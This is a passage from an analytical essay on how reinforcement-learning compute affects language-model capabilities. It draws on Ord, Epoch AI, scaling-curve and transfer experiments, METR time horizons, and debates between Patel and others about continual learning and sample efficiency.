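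The commenter suggested several ways this could happen, including that harder tasks need longer episodes. Ord agreed that this was part of the explanation and estimated its effect. During DeepSeek's RL training, the average attempt grew roughly linearly from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 steps. If attempt length is proportional to the number of steps so far, n, the total number of tokens grows as n², so a hundredfold increase in compute allows only ten times as many steps. If the score rises with log n, it rises with ½ log C, where C is compute, which is half the slope it would have if attempts stayed the same length.

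Longer episodes account for much of the gap between RL and pretraining, but not all of it. Ord estimates six orders of magnitude of compute for RL against two for pretraining, which is three times as many, and longer episodes explain a factor of two. Because episode length affects the slope, a lab can partly control it by capping the length of attempts or penalising long ones, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Doing so might sacrifice some of the gains from thinking for longer.

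The commenter suspected that overfitting also played a part. While RL was cheap, running more compute over the same problems was easier than writing new ones, so models may have become too specialised in their training problems. As compute grows more expensive, writing new problems becomes more worthwhile, and the slope should recover somewhat. Nobody has measured how much RL compute a GPT-sized jump would take, but the commenter therefore guessed 1,000 to 10,000 times more, far less than the million times that Ord estimated.

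### Whether better methods change the slope

Epoch AI responded to Ord in February 2026 in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* Epoch agrees that RL's gains come largely with longer outputs, and that more inference often helps more than more RL when a model can already solve a task by thinking for longer. Epoch is less confident in the figure of 10,000, which rests on a few points read from charts with unnumbered axes. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while RL was a small part of its training costs.

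Epoch AI's main evidence that the slope can change is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). The paper's training method, ScaleRL, had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the group-average method, on comparable problems. Doubling the slope halves the orders of magnitude of extra compute needed for the same gain, so the climb from 20 to 80 would take 100 times more RL compute instead of 10,000, and a GPT-sized jump would take 1,000 times more instead of 1,000,000. The experiments used much less compute than o1 or o3, so they show how much the method can matter but don't establish OpenAI's current slope.

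Epoch also disputes that long chains of thought will stay expensive. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Across tasks, Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of a given level of capability falls 5 to 10 times a year. At that rate, falling costs would offset a tripling of token use in six to eight months.

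This weakens Ord's argument about costs more than the one about slopes. Users who can wait will pay much less, but each new frontier capability is still expensive at first. Epoch AI adds that the trend may overstate how capable cheap models are, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be brittle elsewhere. A model below a certain size also probably can't be a capable general agent, however it was trained.

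### Curves that level off

A straight line on a logarithmic axis has no ceiling, but a pass rate does. Khatri and colleagues therefore fitted a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, to the pass rate R after an amount of RL compute C:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The formula holds for one model and one set of training problems.

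The table shows the share of the possible gain, A − R₀, reached at different amounts of compute. With B = 0.3, a starting score of zero and a ceiling of 100%, the curve closely matches Ord's reading of the o1 chart, including the rise from 33% to about 66% when compute increases 100-fold.

| Compute, relative to C_mid | B = 1 | B = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
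| 10 | 91% | 67% |
| 100 | 99% | 80% |

With B = 1, a lab that has used ten times the midpoint compute has 91% of the gain, and more compute can add at most the remaining 9%. This complicates Epoch's argument, because a better algorithm that steepens the curve lets a lab achieve the gains with less compute but also exhaust them sooner, unless it can raise the ceiling.

Some changes to training raise the performance ceiling. The experiments mostly used a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems and tested on 1,000 problems held out from the same collection. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A different loss function (the formula that turns scores into updates) and a larger model also raised it. Other popular adjustments, such as changing the order of the problems or penalizing length, mostly changed how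 fast the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that led at small scale fell behind with more compute, so a lab that compares methods only on short runs can choose the wrong one.

To test the formula, Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and predicted the scores for the next 50,000. The actual scores followed the predicted curve closely. For a larger model, they fitted the first 16,000 hours and predicted as far as 45,000. This is good evidence that a stable run is predictable, but the predictions extend to only two to three times the compute used for fitting. Ord's argument concerns compute increases by factors of thousands.

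A straight-line forecast can be badly wrong over such large increases in compute. Extending the B = 1 curve's rise from 9% to 50% to 91% in a straight line gives 132% after the next tenfold increase, which is above the 100% maximum. Researchers at Berkeley found in October 2026 that log-linear fits overpredict at higher compute.

### Progress since October 2025

Ord expected another tenfold increase in RL compute beyond GPT-5 to bring one more jump in reasoning, after which cheap RL scaling would end. He concluded that, with pretraining also stalled, "we may have lost the ability to effectively turn more compute into more intelligence".

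Overall progress has not slowed. In Epoch AI's data, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, rose 14 points in the 13 months before Ord's essay, from about 136 in September 2024 to 150 in October 2025. Over the next 13 months it rose 24 points, to 174 with Claude Fable 5.2, according to Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*.

METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time, has a similar trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that it is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, while the best model of March 2025 reached about an hour on the earlier set. Most of these tasks involve software and have checkable answers, which is where RL works best.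 METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that the tasks are much cleaner than real work.

Part of the explanation is that pretraining started improving again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, interprets OpenAI's loss figures to mean that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. That supports Ord's description of the period. But the loss fell sharply from GPT-5.3 on. Ord suspects a measurement artifact, and OpenAI's test set is small. However, Anthropic found a similar pattern when it measured its own models on different text, so an artifact in both companies' data seems unlikely. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's loss stayed at 0.279 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, then fell to 0.250 by April 2026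 and 0.237 with Fable 5.2.

Better methods probably explain more of the recent gains than extra RL compute does. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of that year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including RL. If one of them used 10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining, its RL stage used less than nine times as much, so its gains can't have come from the part of Ord's curve where RL uses hundreds or thousands of times as much compute as pretraining. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, though it would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL.

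Ord's narrower claim, that extra RL compute improves performance only slightly, is compatible with all this. If most of the gains came from algorithms and data, capabilities could climb quickly even while extra RL compute added little. To test how much performance rises with RL compute, a frontier lab would have to publish scores at different stated amounts of it, with the method unchanged. The arithmetic for a tenfold increase in RL compute beyond the point where it equals pretraining compute also still holds. The events of 2026 contradict the premise that pretraining had stalled for good, and they show that small gains from extra RL compute need not slow AI progress as a whole.

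Gains from compute and gains from algorithms are hard to separate. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) points out that many innovations that help a lot in large training runs help little in small ones, so some "algorithmic" gains depend on having more compute. Gains labeled "algorithmic" also include those from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found in small-scale pretraining experiments that data improvements from 2019 to 2025 made training 12 times more efficient, and model improvements 3.7 times. Epoch likewise suspects that better and more varied tasks account for much of the progress in RL.

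Analysts still disagree about how much of the recent acceleration RL caused. METR's November assessment of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz describes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's LessWrong thread opened in 2024, offers a simpler explanation, which is that large-scale RL could have caused speedups at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but reached Anthropic later. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's roughly doubled once, in late 2025.

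If that is right, RL produced a lasting increase in the rate of progress at both companies, which is more than one would expect from Ord's slope. The timing doesn't fit perfectly, however, because Anthropic was probably already getting large gains from RL well before its trend changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored almost 8 points higher than its predecessor on Anthropic's internal version of the index, with the same pretraining loss.

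## Whether the gains carry over to new tasks and to learning on the job

Many of the benchmarks behind these trends test mathematics and programming, which labs train for directly. In the essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord suspects that progress on such benchmarks means less than it used to. Pretraining text covers thousands of subjects the developers never had in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics. When a new GPT model got better at one thing, it usually got better at many others, and users found abilities its developers hadn't known about. Ord hypothesizes that RL, because it supplies so little information, makes a model much better at the skills it trains but produces fewer unexpected abilities.

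Ord cites DeepMind's game-playing systems as precedents. Training on one Atari game usually made it harder for a system to learn another, and an agent that was superhuman at Go couldn't play tic-tac-toe. But those systems had no broad pretraining, whereas a language model starts RL with a great deal of general knowledge.

### Training on mathematics, testing on everything else

Cheng, Huang and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) tested part of this hypothesis in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, using two open models, Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained both on 48,000 mathematics problems with GRPO for 200 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem. They then compared each trained model with the original on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

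| Test | Qwen, before → after | Gemma, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 → 23.6 | 24.4 → 21.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

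After training on the same problems, Qwen improved on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics and got worse on six, while Gemma improved on four and got worse on ten. On eight of the tests, one model improved and the other got worse.

Some of these gains and losses have little to do with ability. Qwen's largest gain, from 12% to 54%, was on CoQA, a set of questions about short passages. Nobody had trained this version of Qwen to act as an assistant, so it probably learned more about giving brief answers than about reading. In one ToolUse example, Qwen made a single correct request for facts about axolotls before RL. After RL, it made the same request, then invented further conversation and repeated the call, so the grader marked it wrong.

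The results support Ord's view that gains outside the trained subject are unreliable, but not the explanation that RL is narrow because it supplies little information. Cheng and colleagues also trained the same two models on 40,000 worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, a method that gives feedback on every token. Gemma then got worse on all 14 outside tests, and Qwen on ten. Several scores fell to exactly zero, which suggests answers in the wrong format. Even so, far more information did not make the models broader. The narrow range of training problems is a more likely cause. With 5,000 programming problems added to its RL training, Qwen scored 30% instead of 24% on CodeContests and 46% instead of 33% on AIME 2024.

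The experiment has no pretraining run to compare with, so it can't tell us whether RL brings fewer unplanned abilities than pretraining did.

### Whether RL teaches new strategies

RL might give a model new ways of solving problems, or it might only make the model use its existing ones more reliably. One way to investigate this is to give the model 1,024 attempts at each problem, both before and after RL training, and measure the share of problems it solves at least once, called Pass@1024. Pass@1 is the success rate for a single attempt.

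Cheng and colleagues found that Pass@1024 fell in 11 of 18 comparisons. On AIME 2024, Qwen's Pass@1 rose from 16% to 33% after training on mathematics, while its Pass@1024 fell from 90% to 83%. The exam has only 30 problems, and the fall comes from two of them. The untrained model had solved one three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. On AIME 2025, Pass@1024 rose by two problems. Neither change in Pass@1024 is statistically significant.

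A programming problem gives firmer evidence that RL can remove an ability. The task is to add up the differences between all pairs in a long list of numbers. Before RL, Qwen solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After RL on mathematics and code, all 1,024 of its programs ran too slowly to pass. The same training raised successes on another problem, about switching on lamps, from 0 to 74.

The clearest gains were on BoxNet, a task the untrained models rarely solved. Training on mathematics alone raised Qwen's Pass@1 from 4% to 10% and its Pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. Adding programming problems raised its Pass@1024 to 67%. Gemma's Pass@1024 rose from 16% to 30%, though its Pass@1 fell slightly.

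However, Pass@1024 can rise without the model learning a new strategy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If training raises p from 0.0001 to 0.001, that chance rises from 10% to 64% over 1,024 attempts, even though the model could already solve the problem before training.

To look at strategies directly, the researchers had Qwen answer 240 questions 16 times each before RL on mathematics and 16 times each after it. Another language model then grouped the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the answers after RL used a method that appeared in none of the 16 earlier answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 answers before RL compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 after RL used a faster binary search.

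A method's absence from 16 samples is weak evidence that it is new. A method that the untrained model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts. A second batch of answers from the untrained model would also contain some methods missing from the first, and knowing how many would make the 12.7% easier to interpret.

Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that a change in a model's preferences among methods is enough to produce both gains and losses on new tasks. Suppose a model uses method A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and the training problems reward A and B equally. In the simplest version of their theory, RL removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B, so A rises to 62.5% and B to 37.5%. The model then does better on a new task that needs A but can't do one that needs C. The theory assumes a fixed set of methods, so it can't settle whether RL ever creates new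 ones.

### How far the results apply to frontier models

Khatri and colleagues tested their scaling curves on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. Cheng and colleagues asked whether gains on other kinds of tasks are equally predictable. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic axis to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two fits were almost identical over the first 200 steps. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included code levelled off and scored below the line's predictions. Forecasts held up well for mathematics but were less reliable for programming and planning.

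Comparing gains across tests gives a rough measure of how much carries over. In the mathematics run, each tenfold increase in compute added about 13 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, and 3 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The AIME gain is close to the roughly 16 points that Ord read off OpenAI's charts.

The experiment was tiny by frontier standards. Its fitted curves imply roughly 4,000 GPU-hours for the first 200 steps, compared with the 140,000 that Nvidia reported for Llama-Nemotron Ultra. Frontier models are also much larger, and labs train them on many kinds of task at once, so the particular gains and losses probably won't carry over to them. But even at that scale, a higher score in a trained subject is probably poor evidence of improvement in an untrained one. A lab that notices its model getting worse at tool use can add tool-use problems to the training. It can't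 do the same for skills specific to one company or one person's work, because nobody has written problems for them.

### Practice without improvement

Patel (2025) says in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* that such skills are a large part of most white-collar jobs. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building tools from language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his podcast. He rated the models about "5/10" at these tasks, and they did not improve. A human editor gets better over months by noticing what the audience likes and examining mistakes. Patel says the models lack continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience on the job after the main training has ended.

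Models do adapt within a session. After Patel had rewritten several bad paragraphs of an essay, the model made good suggestions for later ones, but it lost that understanding when the session ended. A user can write instructions for the next session, but Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student notes on what went wrong. In his analogy, no student learns to play, however good the notes become, because none of them gets to practice.

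In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz disputes the comparison, arguing that the notes can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the teacher can bring back the same student in the same state of mind as often as needed, and the student can use other software. For the essays, Mowshowitz suggests giving the model a collection of past edits at the start. That seems right, since a few rewritten paragraphs were enough within a session.

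Patel's better example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which replaces a long session with a summary to save space. It sometimes undoes a hard-won optimisation because the summary omits the reason for it. Mowshowitz would put the reason in a code comment, but that requires knowing in advance which details will matter.

Patel also doubted that RL can fill the gap. The podcast's editors became good without anyone building an RL environment (a set of practice tasks with an automatic scorer) for each part of their work. A smarter model might build its own practice tasks from a user's comments, but he thought this sounded very hard and might not work for every kind of feedback.

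The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply Mowshowitz reproduces, thinks the difference between how people and AI models learn is one of degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles an RL update. AI models judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but they are improving at both. Greenblatt thought ordinary fine-tuning with a little RL would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems, but that no company had yet made this easy to use.

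This is persuasive for skills that a model already gets right some of the time, but less so for facts it would never guess. Tan and colleagues tried to teach a model arbitrary codes with GRPO, and it learned none of them, whereas a new employee can learn a client's account number by being told. To learn from the comment itself, and not only from a score, a model would need a different method from the RL that labs have scaled up.

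Greenblatt also questioned whether the inability to learn on the job was what held models back most. In June 2025, models could not match a human given three hours on a software task, usually because they were poor agents or got confused. The growth in METR's time horizons since then suggests that Greenblatt was right about software, but METR's tasks don't require a model to get to know a particular employer.

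### Patel's forecasts

One of the three forecasts in Patel's June 2025 essay was that less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped then. He was answering Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who had told him that white-collar work should be automated within five years even if progress stalled, because data on the tasks is easy to collect. Progress didn't stop, so the forecast can't be tested directly.

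Patel also gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including hunting for receipts and emailing people for invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. Patel gave the same odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar role. For example, an AI video editor would, after six months, know the channel and its owner's preferences as well as a human would.

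Two of the reasons for caution about when AI will be able to do taxes concern RL. An AI might have to work for two hours before anyone could score the result, and there isn't a large body of recorded computer use to pretrain on. Mowshowitz replied that most of the work breaks down into short steps that are easy to check, such as finding the right menu, and he was inclined to bet on earlier dates for both achievements. Training on short steps should help a good deal, but it won't necessarily teach a model to notice a missing receipt.

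Patel also argued that simple ideas take a long time to work in practice, citing the two years between GPT-4 and o1. Mowshowitz estimated that implementing a working idea took about four months, and that most of the two years went to finding the idea and committing to it. The two-year figure seems more relevant to continual learning, which still needs a working idea.

### Whether automated researchers could solve the problem

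Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, agreed with most of the essay but gave humanlike continual learning even odds by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. He expected AI to surpass human programmers around early 2028, after which research would speed up so much that methods that seem likely to arrive in 2032 would arrive by the end of 2028. In the scenario, continual learning starts crudely, with developers training the model on new workplace data weekly and then daily.

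Patel rejected this in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, comparing it to a business that loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. Patel called it "super implausible" that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn would discover the learning algorithm that people have sought for most of a century.

The argument has a gap, because a researcher can find a way to produce an ability without having it themselves, especially if experiments can show which methods work. METR has attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI systems doing AI research. This is some evidence for the first step in Kokotajlo's argument, but it doesn't show that faster research will solve this problem by 2028.

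Labs pay for RL environments that teach models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. Patel also argued that this spending is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. But a lab that expected continual learning in three years could still earn money from Excel skills in the meantime. Training on enough different environments might also help a model learn new tasks faster. A lab could test this by varying the number of training environments and measuring how quickly each model learns an unfamiliar task.

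Patel considered another objection, that teaching a skill once during training is more efficient than teaching it separately for every user. Patel accepted this for common tools like browsers, but not for skills that differ between workplaces. A biologist had described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, and an AI researcher had answered that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel argued that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline to teach them how one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task.

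In the same essay, Patel predicted that labs would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, which would count as progress. He thought human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, a range that includes the earlier date of 2032.

Lab leaders disagree about how much continual learning matters. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that it "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*). The next month he listed it with long-term planning and consistency as a gap in current systems (Business Chief, *DeepMind CEO*). Amodei said in February that he doubted continual learning was needed, but added that nobody knew yet.

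In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues published *Self-distillation enables continual learning*, which proposes a method in which a model serves as its own teacher. A method that lets a model add skills without losing old ones would be progress of the kind Patel expected, but it would still fall well short of the video editor in the 2032 forecast, which has to work out for itself what to learn from six months of ordinary work.

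### Learning inefficiently but once

By June 2026, Patel's focus had shifted from whether models learn on the job to how much data they need to learn anything. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1, 150,000 times as many. After pretraining, labs still need hundreds of experts to write examples for each skill, while an educated adult can learn a new programming language without so many teachers.

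Patel argues that evolution more likely gave humans a good way of learning rather than the knowledge itself, because the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, far too small to hold the parameters of a frontier model. He is responding to the objection that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining for humans.

Another is that larger models need less data, so a model the size of a brain might learn as efficiently as one. Patel checks this against the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to pretraining runs:

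L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes, and the other letters are fitted constants, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. When a developer divides compute optimally between model size and data, the parameter term is about 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so the data term could grow 1.82-fold without raising the loss. The model could then train on about 8.5 times less data (1.82^(1/0.28)), which Patel rounds to 10. That saving is far too small to close the gap with people. However, the formula describes loss in pretraining, not how many examples a trained model needs to learn a new job.

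Patel then concedes much of the commercial argument. A person who had to read every public repository on GitHub to become a competent programmer would not be worth training, but an AI can be, because the developer pays once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. In December, Patel had written that training a fixed set of skills into a model could not automate "even a single job". In the later argument, whether it can depends on how often the job presents problems unlike anything in the training data.

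Patel thinks software engineering presents them daily, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in June 2026, largely because AI makes their work more valuable. Patel also no longer dismisses the idea that automated researchers could solve sample efficiency, but leaves that question for a later essay.
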